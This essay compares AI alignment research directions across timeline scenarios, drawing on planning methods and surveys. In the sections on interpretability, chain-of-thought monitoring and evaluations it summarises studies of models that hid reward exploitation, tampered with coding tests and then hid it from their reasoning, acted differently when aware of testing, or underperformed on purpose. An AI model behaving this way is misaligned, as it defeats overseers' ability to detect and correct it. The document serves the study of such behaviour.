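For AI there are so far mainly proposals. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens if prevention fails, and it recommends testing them with robust decision making. Its main proposal is a registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would record in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, recommends that the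 United States prioritize measures that avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and that keep the country's later options open. This recommendation applies the idea of robustness without using the computer method.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 post, proposes software that would test the plans of AI policy groups against tens of thousands of scenarios. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. Testing alignment research this way would be harder still, because the software needs a model of how actions affect results. Climate analysts can take many of these relationships from physics and economics, but nobody has a tested model of how a million dollars spent on interpretability changes the chance of an AI takeover.

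A modest version of this test is possible without such a model. Lempert and colleagues allow the scenarios to come from expert rules or even a look-up table, so a planner could start from a small table like the funder's and vary the scores, which could take an afternoon with real estimates. In the example, evaluation methods keep the smallest maximum regret until their long-timeline score falls from 4 to 1. But raising their short-timeline score from 6 to 6.5 would be enough to give them the highest expected value at 50/30/20. The funder would learn that the regret result holds even with large errors in the scores, but the expected-value result does not.

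Mogensen and Thorstad question the theory behind the method. People who use it say that they cannot assign probabilities, but doing well in "most" scenarios requires a way to measure how many scenarios there are, and giving each one equal weight looks very much like giving it equal probability. Splitting long timelines into two columns raises the same problem. Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that the method is too new to have a record of good long-term decisions, so the case for it rests on argument. They add that satisficing may permit a strategy that is worse than another in every scenario, as long as both are good enough, and they take this as a reason to state the rule precisely. The funder can avoid this last problem by first removing any direction that does worse than another in every scenario.

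### Plans that need every condition

The same reasoning applies to whole plans. In *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, published in 2026, Michael Dickens distinguishes depth-first plans, in which each step depends on the one before, from breadth-first plans, which have several routes to success. His main example is Google DeepMind's plan, which he considers the best published by a leading AI company. The eight conditions he finds in it are:

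- AI improves at a fairly predictable pace.
- There is enough time to develop safeguards after new capabilities appear.
- Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests bring out dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
- The AI that helps with alignment research is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or people can supervise it safely anyway.
- Google spends enough computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable.
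- An AI capable enough to solve alignment is not already a threat to humanity's survival.
- An AI below the level of superintelligence can solve alignment.

Dickens gives no probabilities, but suppose each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold is then 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If there are three independent routes, each with a 43% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.57³, or about 81%. To reach 81% with one route, a planner would have to raise the chance of every condition from 90% to more than 97%.

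Dickens says in a footnote that counting conditions is only a rough guide, because what matters is the probability that they all hold. A plan with two conditions at 50% each has a 25% chance of meeting both, which is worse than a plan with eight conditions at 90% each.

The eight conditions are also less strict than they look. The fifth can hold in three ways, which Dickens welcomes. Google has a second line of defence, meant to limit the harm a misaligned model can do, so a failed test need not be a disaster. The 43% is therefore better understood as the chance that everything goes as planned, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe should be higher.

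In a breadth-first plan, the second route should work even if the first route's condition is false, and the third should work even if both earlier conditions are false. Dickens thinks this variety matters most at the top level of a plan. A company would gain more from a plan for a world in which AI cannot do alignment research safely than from a fourth backup for one of its tests. He would like AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and governments to require different plans for different takeoff speeds.

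The routes also have to be compatible. No one can put full effort into both racing to build superintelligence first and organising an international halt. One reader of the essay suggested a route that takes few resources and doesn't interfere with the others: publishing many stories in which AI systems behave well and training models on them. The reader thought this was unlikely to have much effect, but that a collection of such measures might.

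### Shared causes of failure

The 81% figure is correct only if the three routes fail independently, but a single fact could defeat all of them. For example, every route might need AI to improve without sudden jumps, which might have a 70% chance. Each route still has a 43% chance overall if it has a 61.5% chance of working without jumps. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.385³), or about 66%. If the chance of no jumps is only 50% and each route still has a 43% chance overall, the chance that at least one works is about 50%, only seven percentage points higher than with one route.

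Dependence has the opposite effect within a single route. If AI improves predictably, people are also more likely to have time for safeguards and to recognise dangerous capabilities. When conditions tend to hold together, the chance that all eight hold is higher than the 43% calculated by assuming independence, and could be as high as 90%. Assuming independence therefore makes a single detailed plan look less likely to succeed than it is, and a set of backups more likely.

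Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they can fail, such as early deception by the model, collusion between AI systems, or tasks that are as hard to check as to do.

Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one are three of the cheapest techniques, and they share nearly all of their weaknesses. A company that used all three would have fewer real layers of protection than it seemed to. By contrast, debate and representation engineering, which reads and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, mostly make up for each other's weaknesses. Debate is vulnerable to collusion but may reveal deception, whereas representation engineering is not affected by collusion but could be fooled by a model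 that became deceptive early. Both fail if models learn dangerous lessons from alignment training, as do all the other techniques except one design that avoids building agents.

Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments, so an individual entry could easily be wrong. Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on any single entry. A technique that fails in different circumstances from the others can deserve more research than a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Planners can therefore add to the table of directions how well each direction would complement the rest, since the existing scores rate each one alone.

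### Robust but mediocre

Some of the rules can favor a direction that is second-rate in every scenario, which is a fair objection to robust choices. Suppose the funder could pay for a direction that scores 4.5 in every scenario. Its maximum regret would be 4.5, lower than that of evaluation methods, but it would not be the best choice in any scenario, and its expected value would be lower than theirs under both forecasts. A funder who followed the regret rule mechanically would choose it, giving up a point of expected value to reduce the worst regret by half a point.

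Regret is best used as a check on expected value. When two directions have almost equal expected value, as quick mitigations and evaluation methods do under the 50/30/20 forecast, the funder gives up almost no expected value by choosing the one with much smaller regret. But regret in an unlikely scenario is a poor reason to reject a direction that is far ahead under every forecast the funder takes seriously.

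Robustness is also the wrong aim for some people. Lempert and colleagues say that it suits decision-makers who worry about losses, and that an entrepreneur or a leader who finds the present situation intolerable may care more about the few futures in which a huge gain is possible. Yudkowsky, who expects humanity to fail to align AI, is in a similar position. If only a score of 7 or more could change the outcome, a reliable 6 would not help, and he should prefer theory or quick mitigations and hope that timelines turn out to suit his choice. Someone who thinks partial successes add up, as Karnofsky does, has much more reason to choose a direction that is useful in every scenario.

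### Specialists in a diversified field

The other objection is that the table is about the whole field, while most readers are choosing a career. A person who divides the next six years between theory, evaluation and quick mitigations may never become very good at any of them. One person therefore usually does better by specialising, at the risk of preparing for a future that doesn't happen.

For the field as a whole, returns usually diminish as more researchers join a direction, because the first few take the most promising problems. Suppose, in the invented example, that each score is the benefit the whole field would achieve if everyone worked on that direction. Suppose also that a direction's benefit grows with the square root of its share of the researchers, so that four times as many people do twice as much good, and that the benefits of different directions add up.

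| Division of the field | Expected value at 50/30/20 | Expected value at 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on quick mitigations | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Everyone on theory | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Everyone on evaluation methods | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| One third on each | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Best division for that forecast | 8.4 | 8.2 |

The best division at 50/30/20 puts 46% of researchers on quick mitigations, 10% on theory and 44% on evaluation methods. At 20/30/50, the best division is 19%, 43% and 37%. Dividing researchers equally does almost as well in both cases, so a diversified field has much less need to settle disagreements about timelines than a funder who can pay for only one team. This result depends on diminishing returns. If a direction achieves nothing until it has fifty people, a small field would do better to fully staff one or two directions.

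Someone choosing a career can compare how much one more person would add in each direction, which depends on how many people already work on it. Under the square-root assumption, the value of one more person is proportional to a direction's expected value divided by the square root of its share of researchers. Suppose 80% of researchers work on quick mitigations, 15% on evaluation methods and 5% on theory. With scenario weights of 50/30/20, one more person adds about 2.3 times as much in evaluation methods as in quick mitigations, and about 1.9 times as much in theory, even though theory has by far the lowest expected value. Someone more than about 20% better at theory than at evaluation would add more in theory.

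Different institutions can specialise too. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects take on the techniques that would make AI systems less capable or more expensive, because companies in a race are unlikely to pay for them. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, such as training AI systems not to resist being shut down, in case today's methods produce systems that resist.

This can work without anyone coordinating it, but people do have to disagree somewhat. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* considers it plausible that many policy groups with partly unrelated plans would muddle through a shock, because a few of them would happen to be ready for it. If they all based their plans on one shared model, anything missing from the model would leave them all unprepared at once. The same could happen to alignment researchers if they all filled in their tables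 from the same few forecasts and then moved to the top-ranked direction.

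## Which research directions hold up across scenarios?

Real research directions are harder to score than the funder's invented ones, because each works only if a particular assumption about future AI is true. Some depend on a behavior of today's models that a single redesign could remove. Others depend on very little about future models but have so far given developers almost nothing they can use.

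*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly catalogue by Arb Research, helps to compare research directions. It sorts the field's public work from December 2024 to November 2025 into several dozen agendas. The accompanying table estimates how many people work full time on many of them and gives most a "target case" of average, pessimistic or worst, which is roughly how hostile a world the work could handle.

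### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight usually uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, either by having them debate before a judge or by having a weaker, trusted model monitor a stronger one.

All versions of scalable oversight assume that the supervisor is not too far behind the system it supervises. For debate, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also assumes good human input, meaning that people's judgements reliably reward correct answers on the questions that reach them. Debate also needs a way round obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater could find with any feasible amount of computation, because a dishonest debater could win with one every time. According to the paper, a new form of debate avoids this problem, but only if the reasoning being debated is stable, so that small changes in the probabilities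 fed into it do not change the result much. A question whose answer flips when one input moves from 50% to 51% would not qualify, and nobody knows how many important questions in alignment research are like that.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games, including a debate and one in which a player hides a backdoor in code for the other to find. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model checked a stronger one, which then became the trusted model for the next step. With an overall gap of 400 points on the rating scale used in chess, where the stronger player is expected to score about 91%, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor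 game and 9.4% in a war game. The success rates fell further for stronger systems.

Parlour games only loosely resemble supervising a research AI, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. Debate did far better than the other methods and still failed about half the time. Oversight is therefore most useful when AI improves in small steps and each system can check the next, and it is of little use after a jump. It is also weaker when the judge resembles the model it checks, because a judge is least likely to notice errors it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

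If developers stopped training AI on judgements of its work, oversight would lose its role in training, but people would still need to check what AI systems produce. Even when supervision fails, it is useful to know where it breaks. *Weak-to-strong generalization*, in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives a plan for that agenda that includes tracking whether each technique stops working as capabilities rise. It estimates that only 2 to 20 people work on the agenda full time.

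### Interpretability

Interpretability has an ambitious form, which tries to reverse engineer a whole network, and a pragmatic form, which uses light tools such as probes. A probe looks for one concept, such as deception, in a network's internal state.

Interpretability has long had a reputation for being useful whatever happens. *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, a draft that Nanda later called extremely out of date, gives it as the main example of "robustly good approaches", work that seems good in many scenarios and needs no specific story about how AI goes wrong. Nanda added that this was a rough heuristic, and that interpretability often implicitly assumes that people can understand a network at all.

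The ambitious form of interpretability also depends on having enough time, and both forms depend on future AI being built enough like today's for the tools to still work. In 2025 the ambitious form, reverse engineering, still had far more people. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety counts 100 to 200 full-time researchers and 33 papers for it, against 30 to 60 people and 3 papers for the pragmatic form. Its entry *Pragmatic interpretability* lists Nanda among the names associated with this work and justifies it by quick results, such as monitors that detect hidden goals.

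The best test of interpretability as a safeguard is probably the auditing trial that the bumpers plan relied on. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know about the training objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

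The result supports giving auditors access at least as much as it supports interpretability, since several methods worked once a team had access. It also comes from one model whose objective researchers had planted, and an objective that arose without planting might leave fewer traces. Still, incomplete interpretability tools were already useful. On short timelines, planners can count on these light tools but not on a complete account of how a model works. Under a new paradigm, most of both would be lost, but the practice of auditing would remain.

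### Readable chain of thought

Many AI systems now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. Researchers have people or other AI systems read it for signs of deception or sabotage. They also study how to keep it readable.

Of the six directions, monitoring models' reasoning rests on the narrowest assumption, that models have to do their difficult thinking in words and developers avoid training them out of it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by tampering with the tests. A weaker model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, but only 60% when it could see just the actions. When the researchers penalised the model heavily enough in training for thinking about cheating, it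 kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

The assumption that models' reasoning will stay readable is weakening, though nobody set out to break it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. This is only one model, and a less readable chain of thought is still better than none. But Hobbhahn listed readable reasoning among the essentials if AGI arrives in 2027, and planners can't rely on it then if the leading models are already moving away from it.

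If AI reasoning became unreadable, developers would have to rely on monitoring actions, which missed four in ten cheats in OpenAI's experiment. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety table gives chain-of-thought monitoring an average target case, which seems right, as it offers little protection against a model determined to hide its thinking. Chain-of-thought monitoring probably wouldn't survive twenty years, because developers would have many chances to find a more efficient way for AI to think. Only a negotiated slowdown might preserve it, because the pressure to adopt unreadable designs would ease, as in *AI 2040*, and governments could forbid them.

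### Evaluations and deliberately misaligned models

Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Researchers check these tests on intentionally misaligned models, like the one in Anthropic's audit.

Behavioural tests assume that a system acts the same way when nobody is testing it. This assumption was a problem for *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

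That is about a thirtyfold reduction. However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested, and the team found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to test awareness, and the study cannot determine how much. The team could see the problem only because the models' reasoning was readable, so evaluations will be harder to interpret if chains of thought become less readable.

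If AI systems learned to recognise every test, evaluations could still reveal dangers. A system that helps to design a weapon in a test can certainly do so, whether or not it recognised the test. But developers could no longer trust a clean result as evidence of safety, and safety cases usually need such evidence.

Individual tests go out of date quickly, but tests are needed in all the sets of scenarios compared earlier. Many people already work on them. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* lists 34 papers on testing capabilities, and the full list in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* adds 13 on deception, 9 on models that underperform on purpose and 57 on attacking current models to see what they do. By the square-root reasoning used for the field as a whole, one more person adds less here than the direction's usefulness suggests, unless they work on less crowded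 parts, such as tests that a model cannot recognise.

### Automated alignment research

Handing alignment research to AI systems assumes that AI becomes good at research before it becomes too dangerous to trust with the work, that people can tell good results from bad ones, and that there is time to use the results. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. mainly doubt the second assumption.

Anthropic's study of August 2026 is the best evidence that AI can do at least part of the work. Its automated researchers mitigated ten target failures, and 28 human researchers covered seven of those ten. This is not a ten-to-seven win for AI, because the other three failures have no human results, which doesn't mean that people tried and failed to fix them. Even on the seven, a fair comparison would require both sides to have the same time, computing power and advance knowledge of what to fix.

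The bigger limitation is that someone had already identified each failure and could check whether a fix worked, which is where AI ought to be strongest. The study provides much less evidence about failures that nobody has noticed. Leaders in the field are divided on automated alignment research. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports on a meeting in early 2026, lists among the main debates whether it is a genuine strategy or merely a hope.

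If AI turns out to be unsafe to use for alignment research, the systems built for it would be no use, but the lists of known failures and the methods for scoring fixes would still help human researchers. On long timelines, most work on today's research agents has little lasting value, because better agents will replace them. The effect of a negotiated slowdown depends on whether its terms let researchers use very capable AI, as in *AI 2040*, or only existing models.

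### The mathematical theory of agents

Theorists of agency try to define concepts such as goal, agent and optimisation precisely, and to prove what must be true of any system that fits the definitions. They hope the results will apply to any AI, however its developers built it.

One example is *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). The paper proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals requiring many steps must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. This model can be recovered just by asking the agent to choose between suitable goals, and it must be more accurate the less often the agent fails and the longer the goals it can manage. The proof does not depend on experiments with large AI systems. It implies that auditors examining such an agent can expect it to contain a world model.

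That is still some way from a safeguard, which would require extracting the model from a system acting in the real world, where the list of possible goals is endless. Most work in this direction has the same gap, and assumes there will be enough time to close it or AI systems that can close it quickly. It also assumes that future AI will be enough like an agent to fit the definitions. Many of the theorems would not apply to an AI that only predicts and explains, without pursuing goals.

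*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes an agenda called High-Actuation Spaces. Its supporters say that current interpretability and alignment work assumes a stable computing "substrate", namely linear algebra running on graphics chips. They argue that if later AI runs on something else, such as hardware modelled on the brain, methods like probes and steering (adjusting a network's internal state to change its behaviour) will not transfer. They would rather learn to infer a system's goals in a way that doesn't depend on what it runs on, and they hope that category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, can guarantee that this is valid.

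There is also a case for doing theoretical research early, even if today's methods last a long time. People can steer developers away from a dangerous design only while it is immature, because once a working version is public, nobody will be able to stop others from improving it. Evidence about which designs can be made safe therefore has to arrive years before the designs do, and experiments cannot provide it because there is nothing to experiment on.

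The usual objection to theoretical alignment research is that it may produce a safe way of building AI that is also slow and expensive. A developer with a long lead could adopt such a method, but few companies in a close race would. This is a fair worry about some proposals, but theorists have not yet settled whether safe methods must be slow and expensive, and a negotiated slowdown would considerably weaken the objection.

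The stronger argument for paying attention to theory now is how few people work on it. The theory agendas in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety table add up to between 14 and 73 full-time researchers, some of whom may be counted more than once. This total excludes agent foundations, which has no staffing estimate. Reverse engineering of neural networks alone has 100 to 200. A planner who gives a paradigm change even a 20% chance would struggle to justify that ratio, unless they also think that theory cannot succeed.

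### Maps of the field

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram linking contested claims about AI to one another and to the research that follows from them. The disputes include whether advanced AI will be a single goal-directed agent or a collection of narrow services, whether machine learning will scale up to AGI, and whether there will be a sudden jump on the way. The diagram was meant to help researchers find exactly where they disagreed. It covers only the part of the field that interested Cottier and Shah, and it predates ChatGPT by three years, so it is now mostly useful as an example of how to link research directions to assumptions. Shah was later first author of the DeepMind paper with the five assumptions.

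The shallow reviews are broader and more current, but they seldom record assumptions. One exception is the *Inference-time* entry on steering in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, which lists about eleven, including that language models might scale to AGI, that progress is generally smooth, that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that it learns roughly human concepts. Most other agendas would need a similar list.

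The review instead matches agendas to problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* counts how many agendas could help with each of thirteen difficulties:

| Problem | Agendas that address it |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify, and small errors matter | 24 |
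| A superintelligence can hack software that supervises it | 13 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| The plans needed may be too complex for people to verify | 0 |

These are quick judgements by reviewers who spent about two hours on each agenda and say they are not specialists in almost any of it. A researcher at AE Studio complained that the company's entry listed papers that did not exist and had an obvious placeholder for one link. Asked separately about AI assistance, the reviewers said they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. The table is therefore a decent guide to where people are working, but not a reliable source on any single entry.

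In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), John Wentworth advises researchers to look for bottlenecks that appear in many different plans rather than commit to one plan, which will probably change. Work on such a bottleneck stays useful when a particular plan fails.

Five of the six directions share a bottleneck, which is telling an honest system from one that has learned to look honest. Debate judges have to do this, as does anyone who reads a chain of thought, grades a test or accepts results from an automated researcher, and auditors want interpretability for the same purpose. The 26 agendas in the second row suggest that researchers have noticed the problem. Automated research and debate also depend on whether people can verify a plan too complex for them to follow, and the count of agendas for that problem is zero. The zero is partly an artefact, because some work on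 oversight surely bears on the problem. Still, the problem fits Wentworth's rule, which is to look for recurring bottlenecks that almost nobody is working on.

### What experts choose when asked

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey to rank technical directions. Of the 515 researchers invited, most of whom had written papers that the survey cited as examples, 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each rated the areas they knew, from a list of 105, on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if spending $10 million on it over two years would bring significant progress. An area's promise score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, each out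 of five.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
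| Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

Only three or four people rated each of these areas, except the fourth, which nine people rated, so a single different answer could reorder the list. People also rated their own specialities, which may be why 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

The two-year horizon in O'Brien and colleagues' survey works like a scenario assumption, though respondents weren't asked to assume a scenario. A project that first produces results in its sixth year scores as badly as one that never does. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this puts slower work at a disadvantage. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Christiano's diamond vault illustrates, got 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, for a promise score of 13.8. If a ten-year horizon had led respondents to raise tractability to 4.25 as well, it would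 have scored 18.06 and tied for ninth place out of 105.

Theoretical areas came near the bottom of the survey, which people often cite as a reason to dismiss theory, but this tells us little about the theory of agents. The areas O'Brien and colleagues name belong to classical machine-learning theory, such as the question of why networks with far more parameters than they need still work.

A second survey asked broader questions, but it is more useful here because it also asked for timelines. The organisers of a summit on existential risk polled attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to publish their answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median estimate of 2033 for the year by which there is a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs. Respondents could pick up to three of fourteen fields as most in need of significantly more resources.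 Advocacy, policy and corporate campaigning came first, and technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

Of these surveys' results, that split comes closest to showing how priorities depend on assumptions, and it is consistent with the argument that takeover risk is higher on short timelines. But an attendee, Jan, objected that the guests came largely from one intellectual cluster, representing perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and had read memos by its leading members beforehand. One organiser accepted the first point but thought the memos had little effect.

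Nobody seems to have asked a large group of people what they would fund if AGI came in 2028, and what they would fund if it came in 2045. Official lists of priorities do not fill this gap. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) organizes research by policy area and by stage, starting with assessing risk and moving on to building trustworthy systems.

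### Six directions in four futures

The table rates work that starts now. "Short timelines" means powerful AI within about three years, built much as AI is today. "Long timelines" means about twenty years without a paradigm change. A paradigm change has its own column because it could come early or late.

Evaluations are the only research direction that isn't weak in any scenario, and theory is weak in only one. The two are least useful in different scenarios, so they make a better pair than evaluations and chain-of-thought monitoring, which both work best on short timelines and both work less well when a model hides what it is doing.

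| Direction | Short timelines | Long timelines | Change of paradigm | Negotiated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Strong if AI improves in small steps, weak after a jump | Strong, with time to fix problems such as obfuscated arguments | Partial: checking AI's work survives, but training on judgements may not | Strong, because slower steps keep supervisors close behind |
| Interpretability | Partial: light tools only | Strong | Weak: most tools belong to one kind of network | Strong, even under a halt, since existing models can be studied |
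| Readable chain of thought | Strong but already eroding | Weak: too many chances to lose it | Weak | Partial: less pressure to abandon it, and governments could require it |
| Evaluations and misaligned test models | Strong as an alarm, less so as proof of safety | Partial: tests expire, methods of testing last | Partial: tests of behaviour carry over, test models need rebuilding | Strong: governments need to know when it can end |
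| Automated alignment research | Strong for problems with checkable answers | Weak: better agents will replace today's | Partial: scoring methods survive | Strong if capable AI is allowed, weak under a halt |
| Mathematical theory of agents | Weak, unless AI systems can finish it | Strong | Strong, if the new systems are still agents | Strong, because there is time and no race |

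## How does one notice a failed assumption, and how have earlier ones fared?

Comparing six directions in four futures helps a planner only if they can tell, early enough to change course, which future is arriving. RAND researchers began working on this problem in the late 1980s, when the US Army was planning up to thirty years ahead by extrapolating current trends. Extrapolation works poorly when the future is very uncertain, so the researchers replaced it with assumption-based planning, in which planners identify what an existing plan assumes and how they would notice if an assumption stopped being true.

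### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, whose 2002 book gives the fullest account of the method, divides it into five steps and applies them to his dinner plan, in which the couple hope to eat on a restaurant's patio:

1. List the assumptions. Both people are free on Friday, the patio has a table, the weather will be warm and the car will start.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it before the plan is complete. Every dinner for two depends on the guest being free, but that assumption is much shakier for a first date than for a spouse's birthday.
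3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing. A morning forecast of evening rain is one.
4. Plan shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold. The planner can reserve the table and take an unreliable car to a garage.
5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. The planner can ask a neighbour today about borrowing a car on Friday.

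An alignment planner who relies on readable chains of thought could try to persuade developers not to train models in ways that hide their reasoning. The planner could also hedge by funding methods that work without readable reasoning.

In a 1993 report on the method, Dewar and three colleagues suggest shortening a long list of assumptions by ranking them by risk, which is roughly each one's importance multiplied by its chance of failing. They advise planners to be reluctant to cut, because a military planner in the 1980s could easily have dismissed the disappearance of the Soviet threat to Europe as too unlikely.

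Signposts are the hardest part. Dewar and his colleagues want them to be unambiguous and genuine. One Army exercise included a scenario in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Neither a single UN intervention nor three interventions in the next four conflicts would show that this had happened, so planners have to decide beforehand how much evidence would be enough. Technological signposts were clearer, since a rival usually demonstrates a weapon some time before fielding it. A signpost is genuine if nobody is faking it. An opponent can send false messages, and for an AI developer, the model being tested may also underperform on purpose.

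The report's best example comes from Shell, which was considering a huge platform for a North Atlantic gas field. The investment made sense only if gas stayed expensive, and prices could collapse if European countries dropped an informal agreement that limited Soviet suppliers to 35% of their market. Shell's planners therefore looked for signs of political opening in Moscow and named people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Dewar and his colleagues took the story from a book by Peter Schwartz and could only presume that Shell acted on its plans, so it is better evidence that people can choose good signposts than that companies use them.

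### Signposts for two assumptions about AI

CFG, a European think tank, has turned several vague ideas about AI into checkable thresholds. It counts AI R&D as automated when AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast, and it calls a developer a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors. These definitions are good for sorting scenarios, but a planner who waited for the threefold speedup would get no earlier warning, so signposts should include weaker signs as well.

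The table applies the method to DeepMind's assumption that capabilities rise smoothly with inputs and to a company's assumption that it can delay for safety. The thresholds are invented, but the figures in the first column follow the evidence Shah and colleagues gave for continuity.

| | Capabilities rise smoothly as inputs grow | The leading company can wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost that the assumption has failed | On ten unrelated tests chosen in advance, a new model goes from under 10% to over 90% on three or more, with less than ten times its predecessor's training computation | Rivals match the leader's newest model within three months, twice in a row |
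| Weaker sign | Forecasts based on smaller models miss scores on broad tests by more than 20 percentage points | A company ends a safety pause early and gives competition as the reason |
| Who can see it | Developers, and evaluators with access to unreleased models | The same people, since the public can compare only released models |
| Shaping action | Train in smaller steps and test after each one | Arrange for several companies to pause together |
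| Hedging action | Build containment for a model much more capable than expected | Develop safeguards that a company can install within weeks |

### Has progress been smooth?

The sharpest jump of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded a best score of about 0.5% at its release in March, 30% in July and 62.7% in September. The foundation reported the September score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

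This is not strong evidence against continuity, for two reasons. First, a smooth improvement in skill can produce a sudden improvement in scores. Suppose a model solves an environment only if it gets ten steps in a row right. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it solves 0.6% of the environments. At 89% per step it solves 31%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The score goes from nearly zero to a majority while the per-step success rate rises by a little over half.

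The second reason is that DeepMind's claim is about general capabilities and allows narrow ones to jump. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. A jump in general capability would have shown up as a break in the index's trend.

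Another result from the same ARC-AGI-3 test is more worrying. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% when run with different software, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Shah and colleagues warned that continuity could fail if somebody found a new way of using a model that was already public, and here a change of software alone raised the score by 37 percentage points.

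METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Progress was faster but still smooth. The measure no longer works as a signpost, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by May 2026. The next model could therefore be much more capable without the chart showing it.

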